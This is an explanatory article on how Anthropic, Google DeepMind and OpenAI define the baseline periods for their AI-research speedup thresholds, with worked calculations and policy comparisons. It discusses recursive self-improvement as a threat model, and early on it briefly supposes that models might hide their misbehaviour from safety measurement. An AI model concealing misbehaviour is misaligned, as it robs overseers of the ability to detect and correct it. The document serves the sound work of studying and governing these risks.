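# Fixed and recent baseline periods for AI research speedup thresholds

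## What a speedup multiplier measures and why it needs a baseline

Some AI companies have set speedup thresholds, which concern how fast AI research is improving models. Most of their other safety thresholds concern what a model can do, such as help an amateur make a chemical weapon. Once progress reaches a stated multiple of an earlier pace, such as two or five times, the company treats AI-driven research as a serious hazard that calls for stronger safeguards. The multiple compares the present rate of progress with the rate in a baseline period, whose pace counts as 1x.

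### Why companies watch the pace of research

AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a worrying feedback loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces still better systems. Software is the near-term concern because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. If research became fully automated, historical rates of return on research held, and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

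Safety work and public institutions might not keep pace with faster AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety is harder to measure than capability, especially if models hide their misbehaviour, so automated researchers may advance it less. Governments already take years to understand a new technology and respond to it. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, for example, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. People who do less of the research also lose the practice they need to catch errors in it. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adds that faster AI research alone could bring on all the other dangers on its list very quickly.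 *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, similarly says that many years of progress could fit into months, with enormous effects on national security and society.

However, acceleration is limited because ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power, some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more. On the calibration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), acceleration would sustain itself without growth in staff or computing power only if each extra point on a common capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. The researchers roughly estimate that each point actually raises it by 9%, though they think this figure is rising. Progress can therefore run at twice its old pace without the acceleration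 sustaining itself, so crossing a twofold threshold doesn't establish how strong a company's feedback loop is.

### The ratio and the rates that go into it

The acceleration multiplier, *m*, is the current rate of progress divided by the rate in the baseline period:

*m* = *r*(now) / *r*(baseline)

If models gain 30 points a year on some index today, the multiplier is 2 against a period in which they gained 15 a year, and 1.5 against a period in which they gained 20. "Twice as fast" therefore has a definite meaning only once someone picks both the period and *r*, for which there are three usual candidates.

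**Effective compute** is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so that hardware and software gains count in one unit. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, treats it as training computation multiplied by the "compute multipliers" that researchers discover. If reaching a fixed benchmark score takes half as much computation this year as last year, algorithms have contributed a factor of two. Growth in this algorithmic factor is called software progress. Developers can count their computation but have to infer the algorithmic factor. Estimates of its growth collected by Cunningham and colleagues range from 1.5x a year for small-scale pretraining to 10x a year for the whole process of building a model.

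A **capability index** is one score per model, estimated from many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, and Anthropic keeps an internal version called AECI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains how such a score can work, using an index for mathematics. Each question has a difficulty and each model an ability, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. This puts models tested on different benchmarks on the same scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Here *r* is measured in points per year. Epoch AI can also combine index scores with data on training computation to estimate how much of the gain came from better software.

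A model's **time horizon** is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given success rate, usually 50% and sometimes 80%. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 3 could manage software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of twelve hours two years later. The rate *r* is the number of times the time horizon doubles in a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. This makes a multiplier difficult to estimate, because *r*(now) depends entirely on the newest models, which are the difficult ones to measure.

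Other choices of *r* can give very different multipliers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes that developers share a measure of how well their models predict unseen text, and includes OpenAI's own record. From that record, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Anthropic's progress on a capability index over roughly the same months was about twice as fast as before. These results need not conflict, because they concern different companies and because prediction error leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes. But progress would look well past a 5x threshold on the first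 measure and far short of it on the second.

### Comparing exponential growth

Effective compute and time horizon grow exponentially, which means that in a steady period they multiply by about the same factor each year. Doubling the rate of such growth means fitting two years of growth into one. In an example from Anthropic, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple over a baseline year, so effective compute grows 9x. Doubling that rate gives growth of 9 × 9, or 81x, in a year, rather than 18x.

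In general, if a quantity grows by a factor *G* each year, its rate of progress is log *G*, and the multiplier is a ratio of logarithms:

*m* = log *G*(now) / log *G*(baseline)

If effective compute grows 18x in a year against a baseline of 9x, the speedup multiplier is log 18 / log 9, or about 1.32, so progress is about a third faster than the baseline. A fivefold multiplier would require growth of 9 to the fifth power, or 59,049x, in a year, which is ninefold growth about every ten weeks.

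Doubling times give the same result more directly. If the doubling time of the time horizon falls from seven months to four, as Anthropic reports, the multiplier is 7/4, or 1.75. The growth factor rises from about 3.3x to 8x a year, but dividing 8 by 3.3 gives 2.4, which overstates the acceleration.

On a chart with a logarithmic axis, steady exponential growth is a straight line and the multiplier is the ratio of two slopes, so Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting any trend. Scores on a capability index like the one described above already behave like logarithms and need no conversion, because in the underlying model a fixed number of points multiplies the odds of a right answer to a given question by a fixed factor. Shifting the zero of the index or changing the size of a point doesn't affect the multiplier, because both cancel in the ratio. The multiplier does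 assume, however, that a step from 149 to 150 is as large as a step from 129 to 130. If that is wrong, part of any measured acceleration is an artifact of the scale.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

A company can double its researchers' productivity without doubling its rate of progress. Anthropic explicitly distinguishes the two because doubling inputs need not double outputs. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much the two can differ.

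In the example of 9x progress a year, computing power and algorithms each contribute 3x. Doubling the pace means reaching 81x a year, since 81 is 9 squared. If computing power keeps tripling each year, algorithms must contribute 27x, which is 3 cubed, so software progress has to run three times as fast. Cotra puts the requirement at about 2.5 to 3 times, and works with 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share in it.

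Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computation matter about equally, and uses a Cobb-Douglas function in which software progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling software progress without extra experimental computation then requires a ninefold speedup of the researchers, so the range of 2 to 3 for software progress corresponds to 4 to 9 for researcher speedup.

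Under the same assumptions, doubling what every researcher gets done would speed up software progress by a factor of the square root of two, or about 1.41. With computing power growing as before, the overall multiplier would be about 1.21. Effective compute would grow roughly 14x a year, far less than 81x.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so holding the new pace takes an ever larger speedup. Cotra guesses that the required speedup may be around tenfold after several months, but calls the figure very uncertain. The square root is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues describe an existing attempt to measure how well labour can substitute for experimental computation as inconclusive. A smaller speedup of researchers would be enough if the two substitute easily, but no speedup of researchers alone would be enough if every idea needs a fixed amount of testing.

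Counts of code measure research speedup even less directly. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An eightfold rise in code could therefore accompany a speedup multiplier well below 2.

### Fixed, trailing and no-AI baselines

A **fixed baseline** is a period whose dates never change, such as 2018–2024. The period can also be recent. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

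A **trailing baseline**, such as "the previous twelve months", moves forward with the calendar. News coverage tends to use this kind. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) compares the company's pace with its pace a year earlier.

A **no-AI baseline** is the rate of progress that people observed, or would expect, without significant AI contributions to AI research. Anthropic's current policy uses one. Before AI tools were very useful, a company could measure this rate directly. Now that these tools are used everywhere, it has to rely on old data or estimate how fast its researchers would have progressed without them.

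Suppose the pace of progress doubles one January and then holds steady. The multiplier stays at 2 if the baseline is a fixed period before the change. If the baseline is the previous twelve months, the multiplier starts at 2 and falls to 1 by the following January, even though research is still running at twice its old speed. If the pace instead doubled every year, a comparison with the year before would give 2 each time, while a fixed baseline would give 2, then 4, then 8.

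The **crossing date** is the date the multiplier reaches its threshold. Measuring a rate takes months of model releases, so a company or an outside reviewer will usually settle the date in retrospect, and they may not agree. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Around the same time, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. After reading METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Cotra thought the company had already met that threshold.

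The choice of baseline period matters for three reasons. First, growth in computing power directly increases effective compute, so a period in which computing power grew unusually fast sets a higher bar for later periods. Second, AI was already helping researchers in some periods. Anthropic reports that its lines of code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so a baseline that includes 2025 may already contain some of the acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect. Third, the rate of progress changes over time. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, so moving the baseline from one side of that month to the other can change the multiplier by nearly a factor of two.

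## The baselines written into company safety policies

Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each set a speedup threshold relative to a fixed baseline period ending in 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since removed the specific years. OpenAI still uses 2024, although in August 2026 it announced changes to the policy containing its threshold.

### Anthropic's 2018–2024 baseline

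The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, had no threshold for AI research. Anthropic added one in version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, because it was concerned that AI-driven research could produce advances faster than the company could evaluate them. A model could cross the threshold either by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of effective compute.

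To meet Anthropic's threshold for acceleration, the effective training compute of the world's most capable model would have to grow as much in one year as it did in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic roughly estimated the average growth at 35x a year, counting computing power, algorithms and improvements made after training. Doubling that rate meant growth of 35 × 35 in a year, which Anthropic gave as about 1000x. The exact product is 1,225x, but the rounding makes little difference because growth of 1000x is still log 1000 / log 35, or 1.94, times the average rate.

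Using the world's most capable model made this a test of the whole industry's progress. Anthropic would have had to estimate how much computing power its competitors used, and another company's model could have supplied the growth. The calculation also counted growth from any source. Anthropic was looking for models that could cause an acceleration, but the calculation did not separate their contribution from the effect of a year of exceptional spending on chips.

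In version 2.1, effective 31 March 2025, Anthropic split the two routes into separate thresholds, AI R&D-4 for automating the junior researcher and AI R&D-5 for the dramatic acceleration. It did not change the baseline. The same wording appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective 14 May. A model that reached AI R&D-5 would have required, at a minimum, security good enough to stop a state from stealing it.

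For a while the company did not need to calculate a multiplier. Under version 2.2, it could rule out both thresholds by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. By early 2026 its models could do longer tasks than that, so this test was of little further use. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but acknowledged that ruling it out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than the company would like.

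### A shorter wording in February 2026

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February. The new version shortened the threshold for AI research to one sentence. A model would cross the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

Anthropic kept the years and the multiple but dropped most of the definition. It no longer mentioned effective compute, the world's most capable model or the 35x estimate, which left "AI progress" without a measure. The period also became vaguer. "Early 2018 to early 2024" is six years, while "2018 – 2024" could be seven if it runs to the end of December. The test was now based on what a model *could* do instead of growth that Anthropic had observed or projected, so someone would have to judge a hypothetical.

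### Anthropic drops the years

The dated baseline lasted another five weeks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), effective 2 April, uses a no-AI baseline. It again offers two routes across the threshold. One is full automation, where models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is dramatic acceleration, which has two conditions:

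- Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to advance at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to AI research.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or generally higher productivity, so that the trend could lead to still more acceleration.

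The second item is an attribution condition, under which an acceleration counts only if AI's own research work plausibly caused it. Version 3.0 only implied such a condition, through its wording about what a model could do. The standard of proof is low because Anthropic has to find the link plausible but doesn't have to demonstrate it.

On its policy page, Anthropic explained that the February sentence could mean doubling either the rate of progress in overall capabilities or the productivity of researchers. It confirmed that it meant the rate of progress. A productivity threshold would be much easier to reach, because progress speeds up by less than productivity does.

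This explains why Anthropic clarified the definition of "double", but not why it removed the 2018–2024 period. It could have kept the period and specified which kind of doubling it meant, and it gave no reason for the removal. On the policy page, Anthropic called the April revisions minor and said they did not significantly affect the substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to how it applies this threshold. The new baseline appears to be one of them. Outsiders can estimate an average for 2018–2024 from public records, though they may disagree somewhat over methods. The rate Anthropic would expect today without AI's help is hypothetical, and Anthropic has most of the evidence for estimating it.

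Versions 3.2 (29 April) and 3.3 (26 May) list no changes to the threshold for AI research.

### Adding the fastest past rate

Anthropic revised the baseline again in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July. Progress now has to be twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest extended rate it has observed without them. "Extended" means over at least three model generations. In the notation used above:

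*m* = *r*(now) / max[*r*(expected without AI), *r*(fastest observed without AI)]

The revision puts the larger of the two rates in the denominator, so it can make the threshold harder to cross but never easier. Anthropic made the change after discussing a case that it thought the April wording handled badly. Suppose a capability index rose 20 points a year before AI helped researchers much, still rises 20 points a year today, and would rise only 10 without AI. Under the April wording the multiplier is 2, so the threshold is crossed if the attribution condition holds. Under the July wording the multiplier is 1.

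Anthropic argues that such a company may not be on an accelerating path. If other factors keep slowing research down as fast as AI speeds it up, the existing trend could continue, and the threshold is meant to catch the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement". This is reasonable while those factors last. But if they were temporary, such as a shortage of chips, progress could jump once they ended, and the July wording would give no warning unless Anthropic saw the jump coming. The April wording would already have flagged how much of the work AI was doing.

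A small wording change in July also made the attribution condition stricter. Greater acceleration now has to seem likely, whereas the April version required only that the trend "could" lead to it.

History is back in the baseline, but Anthropic now picks out the period by a rule instead of by dates, and several parts of the rule are open:

- **The end of the period.** Anthropic doesn't specify when AI contributions became "significant". A later cut-off could admit a faster stretch of progress, which would raise the bar.
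- **The models that count.** The fastest rate "we've observed" could refer to Anthropic's own models or to the best models from any company.
- **The length of a generation.** If every numbered release is a generation, three of them might fit into a year, and a short burst could set the baseline. If only whole-number versions count, the burst gets averaged into a period of years.

Replacing an average with a maximum can also raise the requirement substantially. If progress averaged 15 points a year over a long period but reached 20 in its best stretch, doubling means 40 points a year instead of 30. The three-generation minimum applies only to the baseline. The faster pace doesn't have to last any set time before the threshold is crossed, because Anthropic can act on what it expects.

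Crossing the threshold also has different consequences than it did in 2025. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The strongest measures in the current policy are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone. A model that crosses the threshold does count as "highly capable" under the policy, which has two main effects. Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report on such a model if the public version is heavily redacted. And if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable, so whether either obligation applies depends on how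 it interprets the baseline. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Google DeepMind's 2020–2024 baseline

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (4 February 2025) contains two thresholds for machine-learning research. A model reaches the lower one if people can use it, or have used it, to make AI progress substantially faster than "2020-2024 rates", with "2x" given as an example. A model reaches the higher one if it can fully automate AI research and development at a competitive cost. For both thresholds, the framework calls mainly for better protection against theft of the model, because a thief with enough computing power could use it to build something more dangerous.

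Google DeepMind's baseline period starts two years later than Anthropic's. If progress was slower in 2018 and 2019 than afterwards, the same pace today is a smaller multiple of Google DeepMind's baseline than of Anthropic's, and if progress was faster in those two years, it is a larger one. The text doesn't specify how to measure or average progress, and it sets no minimum duration. Since 2x is only an example, a reader can't tell whether an acceleration of 1.7x would count as substantial. The faster progress has to result from using the model, but the word "can" means that having the ability is enough, even if it is unused.

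For the higher threshold, Google DeepMind compares the cost of automated research with the cost of humans "augmented by AI tools". As those tools improve, human researchers get more done for the same money, so an automated system has to be more cost-effective to reach the threshold. This baseline therefore changes over time, unlike the fixed 2020–2024 baseline.

By version 3.1, in April 2026, Google DeepMind referred only to "historical rates". The phrase names no years, so nobody can object to the choice of years, but its meaning can change over time. In early 2025, nearly all of the history of AI progress predated serious help from AI. Someone applying the phrase in 2028 might also include 2025 to 2027, which would make it somewhat like a trailing baseline.

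### OpenAI's 2024 baseline

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2*, dated 15 April 2025, has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. They measure different things, but both refer to 2024.

A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold, called High, if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". The threshold is defined by the input to research rather than by how fast models improve, and it doesn't include a speedup multiple. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the 2024 baseline includes the AI tools its researchers were already using that year. A model at this level requires stronger security controls.

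The upper threshold, Critical, is for models capable of "fully automated AI R&D". OpenAI accepts either of two signs that a model has reached it. The early sign, which needs no baseline, is an AI agent that does research at a superhuman level. The late sign is a speedup in which the model causes a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is completing the step from its reasoning model o1 to the next one, o3, in four weeks. If a model reaches Critical, the company has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This consequence is much heavier than those Anthropic and Google DeepMind attach to a speedup, which may partly explain why OpenAI's multiple is higher.

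A one-year baseline avoids the averaging problems of a longer period but makes the result depend heavily on what happened that year. The length of the speedup is also uncertain, because "several months" could mean three months or six. At five times the 2024 pace, three months would contain 15 months' worth of progress, and six months would contain 30.

Company policies also use dated baselines for risks other than research speed. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic used online resources from 2023, reasoning that the comparison would show how much risk the current generations of models were creating. The same reasoning supports a fixed baseline for research speed, since the point is to compare with a world in which AI contributed less. Anthropic's current policy still uses a dated baseline in its threshold for novel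 weapons, which refers, as an example, to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But a rate of research is harder to define than a list of the tools available in 2021, because it requires two dates and a measure of how much changed between them.

### How long the step from o1 to o3 took

If four weeks is a fifth of the original time, as in OpenAI's example, the step from o1 to o3 took about 20 weeks. Whether it did depends on which dates one uses. OpenAI released an early version called o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 5 December. It announced o3, with test results, on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until 16 April 2025, the day after the date on the framework.

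| From | To | Time taken | One fifth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview released | o3 announced | 14.1 weeks | 2.8 weeks |
| o1-preview released | o3 released | 30.9 weeks | 6.2 weeks |
| Full o1 released | o3 announced | 2.1 weeks | 3 days |
| Full o1 released | o3 released | 18.9 weeks | 3.8 weeks |

The interval between the full releases of o1 and o3 is the closest to 20 weeks, so it may be the one OpenAI had in mind. But 106 of its 132 days fall in 2025, which fits poorly with "equivalent progress in 2024". Only the intervals that end with the announcement of o3 fall entirely within 2024, and the one that starts with the full release of o1 is just 15 days long.

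Suppose OpenAI made an equally large step in five weeks. The multiplier would be 4, short of the threshold, if the original step took the 20 weeks that the example implies. It would be 6.2 if the original step ran from the preview to the release of o3, and 2.8 if it ran from the preview to the announcement. Release dates may also be the wrong dates to use. Companies hold finished models back for safety testing and commercial reasons, so the gap between two releases can differ from the time it took to build the better model. OpenAI could use internal dates, such as the end of training, but outsiders could not check the result.

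It is also unclear what would count as an equally large step today. OpenAI could use a capability index to count the points between o1 and o3 and see how long later models took to gain as many, but the framework doesn't name one. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, criticises the threshold because OpenAI has no working definition of a generational improvement, no way to equate progress across releases and no specified number of months. It also objects that a fivefold threshold would be triggered too late. The post adds that self-improvement was the only tracked category for which the safety documentation of GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, listed no external evaluators, so OpenAI would be interpreting its own vague terms.

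The post proposes halting development once METR's 50% time horizon, evaluated by an independent body, passes two months. This threshold would need no baseline, because a time horizon is a level, not a ratio of rates. But it would no longer measure acceleration, so the halt would apply even if a model reached a two-month horizon through steady progress at the old pace.

### The changes OpenAI announced in 2026

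In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework and that it needed an approach that went beyond it. The immediate causes were a security incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI described measures for monitoring, alignment and the isolation of research systems, but offered no new wording for self-improvement.

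The April 2025 framework was still in use two weeks later, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September) found that Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework and linked to the 2025 update. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) covers safeguards during research, internal use and public release. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a version 3, so the fivefold threshold and its 2024 baseline seem to still apply.

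### The wordings compared

Invented numbers can show how much the wordings differ. Suppose everyone agrees on one capability index and agrees that AI caused any acceleration in it. The index rose 10 points a year on average over 2018–2024, 12 over 2020–2024 and 14 in 2024 alone. Over its fastest three-generation stretch without significant help from AI, it rose 16 points a year. It now rises 22 points a year, and Anthropic estimates that it would rise 9 without AI.

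The multiplier is 2.2 against Anthropic's original years, 2.4 against the no-AI baseline of April 2026 and 1.4 against the July version. It is 1.8 against Google DeepMind's years and 1.6 against OpenAI's. On the same facts, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold in March and in May but not in August. Google DeepMind would be just under its example of 2x, and OpenAI would be far below 5x.

| Policy | Baseline period | Multiple | Required duration | Attribution condition | Left undefined |
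|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, versions 2.0–2.2 (from October 2024) | Average of early 2018 to early 2024 | 2x, or about 1000x effective compute | One year's growth, observed or projected | Implied by "ability to cause" | How to separate AI's contribution from other growth |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | 2018–2024 | 2x | Two years' progress in one | Implied by what a model "could" do | Measure of progress; exact end of the period |
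| Anthropic, versions 3.1–3.3 (from April 2026) | No dates; rate expected without significant AI contributions | 2x | No minimum; Anthropic can act on an expected doubling | Automation plausibly a substantial cause; trend could accelerate further | How to estimate the no-AI rate; "significant" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | No dates; the higher of the expected no-AI rate and the fastest one observed over three or more generations | 2x | No minimum; Anthropic can act on an expected doubling | As in 3.1, but further acceleration must seem likely | "Significant"; "generation"; whose models count |
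| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 (February 2025) | 2020–2024; only "historical rates" by version 3.1 | "Substantially", with 2x as an example | None | Acceleration results from use of the model | Measure of progress; averaging; smallest multiple that counts |
| OpenAI, version 2, High (April 2025) | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | None; equal to one strong assistant each | None | The effect must be the model's | Whether the baseline includes AI tools used in 2024 |
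| OpenAI, version 2, Critical (April 2025) | 2024 | 5x | "Several months" | The model causes the improvement | "Generational"; equivalent progress; which dates to count; number of months |

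## How growth in computing power enters the baseline

Only Anthropic's original threshold puts a number on its baseline, so it is the only one whose baseline outsiders can break into components. In a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic derives the 35x figure from three annual growth rates: 4.2x from training computation for frontier models, 2.8x from better algorithms, and 3x from improvements made after the main training run. Their product is 35.28. The logarithms of the three rates show how much each source contributed.

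| Source of growth | Growth per year | log₁₀ | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 4.2x | 0.623 | 40% |
| Algorithms | 2.8x | 0.447 | 29% |
| Post-training improvements | 3x | 0.477 | 31% |
| All three | 35.28x | 1.548 | 100% |

Software therefore makes up about 60% of the baseline, at 8.4x a year, and computing power makes up the other 40%. Squaring the unrounded total gives a threshold of about 1,245x in a year.

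The first two factors come from Epoch AI's research. Anthropic calls the third, post-training improvements, an "informal estimate". If these improvements contributed 2x a year, the threshold would fall to about 550x, and if they contributed 5x, it would rise to about 3,500x. Both values are plausible. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, said in a September 2023 talk at Anthropic that a single post-training technique often improves performance in some domain more than a 5x increase in training compute would, and sometimes more than a 20x increase would.

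### Growth from a small base

Epoch AI got the 4.2x slope by fitting a line to models released from about 2018 to May 2024, using only those that ranked among the ten largest by training computation at release. The slope's 90% confidence interval is 3.6x to 4.9x. Epoch AI excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used exceptional amounts of computation for their time. Including them lowers the slope to 3.3x and would lower Anthropic's threshold to about 770x.

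At 4.2x a year, training computation grows about 5,500-fold in six years. Epoch AI attributes the growth since 2018 to more chips (1.7x a year), longer training runs (1.5x) and faster chips (1.4x). On a logarithmic scale, roughly three quarters of this growth came from using more chips for longer, which a company can do by spending more money and waiting.

That was possible because budgets started small. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has grown 2.4x a year since 2016, and projects that the largest runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. At the same rate, one run would cost about $190 billion six years later. Language models started from an especially low base. Epoch AI found that their training computation grew 9.5x a year from June 2017, but that growth among the largest ones slowed to about 5x a year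 around 2020, once they had caught up with the biggest AI systems of other kinds.

Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that frontier models will reach this limit around 2027. If run length stopped growing and nothing else made up the difference, growth in training compute would fall from 4.2x a year to about 2.8x.

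AI companies have not run short of money for computing so far. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending is growing 3x a year. But these budgets also pay for experiments and serving customers, so they don't show how fast individual training runs are growing.

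### Growth in each candidate period

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives a single growth rate of 5x a year for the years since 2020, with no separate rate for 2024 or for 2025–2026. Growth in the largest publicly known training run is a rough substitute. Google's Gemini Ultra held the record at the end of 2023, with about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The first model that Epoch AI puts above 10²⁶ is Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, so the record less than doubled during 2024. It then rose at least fivefold by July 2025, when Grok 4 reached about 5 × 10²⁶. A year later, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run.

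| Period | What the rate describes | Growth in training computation | Growth in effective compute if software adds 8.4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 to May 2024 | Ten largest models | 4.2x a year | 35x |
| Mid-2020 to May 2024 | Ten largest language models | 5.0x a year | 42x |
| 2024 alone | Largest known run | Less than 2x | Less than 17x |
| 2025 | Largest known run | At least 5x | At least 42x |
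| First half of 2026 | Largest known run | None | 8.4x a year |

Starting the baseline in 2020 instead of 2018 raises the baseline rate by only 5% (log 42 / log 35.28 = 1.05). Using 2024 alone would lower it by at least 21%, but that result depends on a few weeks in xAI's release schedule. From Gemini Ultra to Grok 4, the compute record grew tenfold in 19 months, or 4.3x a year, almost exactly the old trend. The pause since then may also reflect secrecy, since companies now rarely publish compute figures.

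The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has also grown unevenly, by about 6x in 2023 and about 2.5x a year since 2024.

### The software speedup that a doubling requires

To double the overall rate, effective compute has to grow by 35.28² in a year. If training computation grows by a factor *C*, software has to supply the rest, and its speedup *s* relative to the baseline is:

*s* = (2 log 35.28 − log *C*) / log 8.4 = (3.095 − log *C*) / 0.924

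| Growth in training computation, *C* | log *C* | Software growth needed in the year | Its logarithm | Software speedup, *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.301 | 622x | 2.794 | 3.0 |
| 4.2x | 0.623 | 296x | 2.472 | 2.7 |
| 10x | 1.000 | 124x | 2.095 | 2.3 |

The test of software is about a third harder to pass when computing power grows more slowly, even though AI is equally useful to researchers in each row.

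When computing power keeps its baseline pace, the formula simplifies to *s* = 1 + 1/σ, where *s* is how many times as fast software progress must be and σ is software's share of baseline progress. An even split gives 3, as in Cotra's example of 9x growth, and Anthropic's 60% gives 2.7. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that algorithms may now account for 60% or 80% of progress. With an 80% share in the baseline, software progress would need to be 2.25 times as fast.

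### Spending surges and spending slowdowns

A burst of spending raises the multiplier even if AI contributes nothing new. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers this as one explanation for the jump in capabilities with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. Training a model five times as large on five times the data takes 25 times the computation. If that increase happened in one year and software progress kept its old pace, the multiplier would be log (25 × 8.4) / log 35.28, or 1.5. Software progress would then need to be only 1.8 times as fast for the multiplier to reach 2. Todd points out that such a jump makes future capabilities arrive earlier, and that the company can't repeat it every year.

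However, growth in computing power alone is unlikely to cross the threshold. If software kept improving at its old pace, training computation would have to grow about 148x in a year. The more realistic danger is that a large purchase of chips makes a modest software speedup look like a doubling, which Anthropic's attribution condition now covers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

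The opposite error, missing a real acceleration, is harder to catch. Suppose AI makes software progress three times as fast while the largest training runs stop growing. Effective compute then grows by 8.4³, or about 593x, and the multiplier is 1.8. This is below the threshold, although the same software progress would have given 2.2 with normal growth in computing power. An attribution condition doesn't help, because it can only disqualify an acceleration that has already reached the multiple. This case would count under Anthropic's April 2026 wording but not under its July wording.

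### When the most capable models are not the largest

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and public estimates have typically been too high. backslashN (2026) reports in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning.

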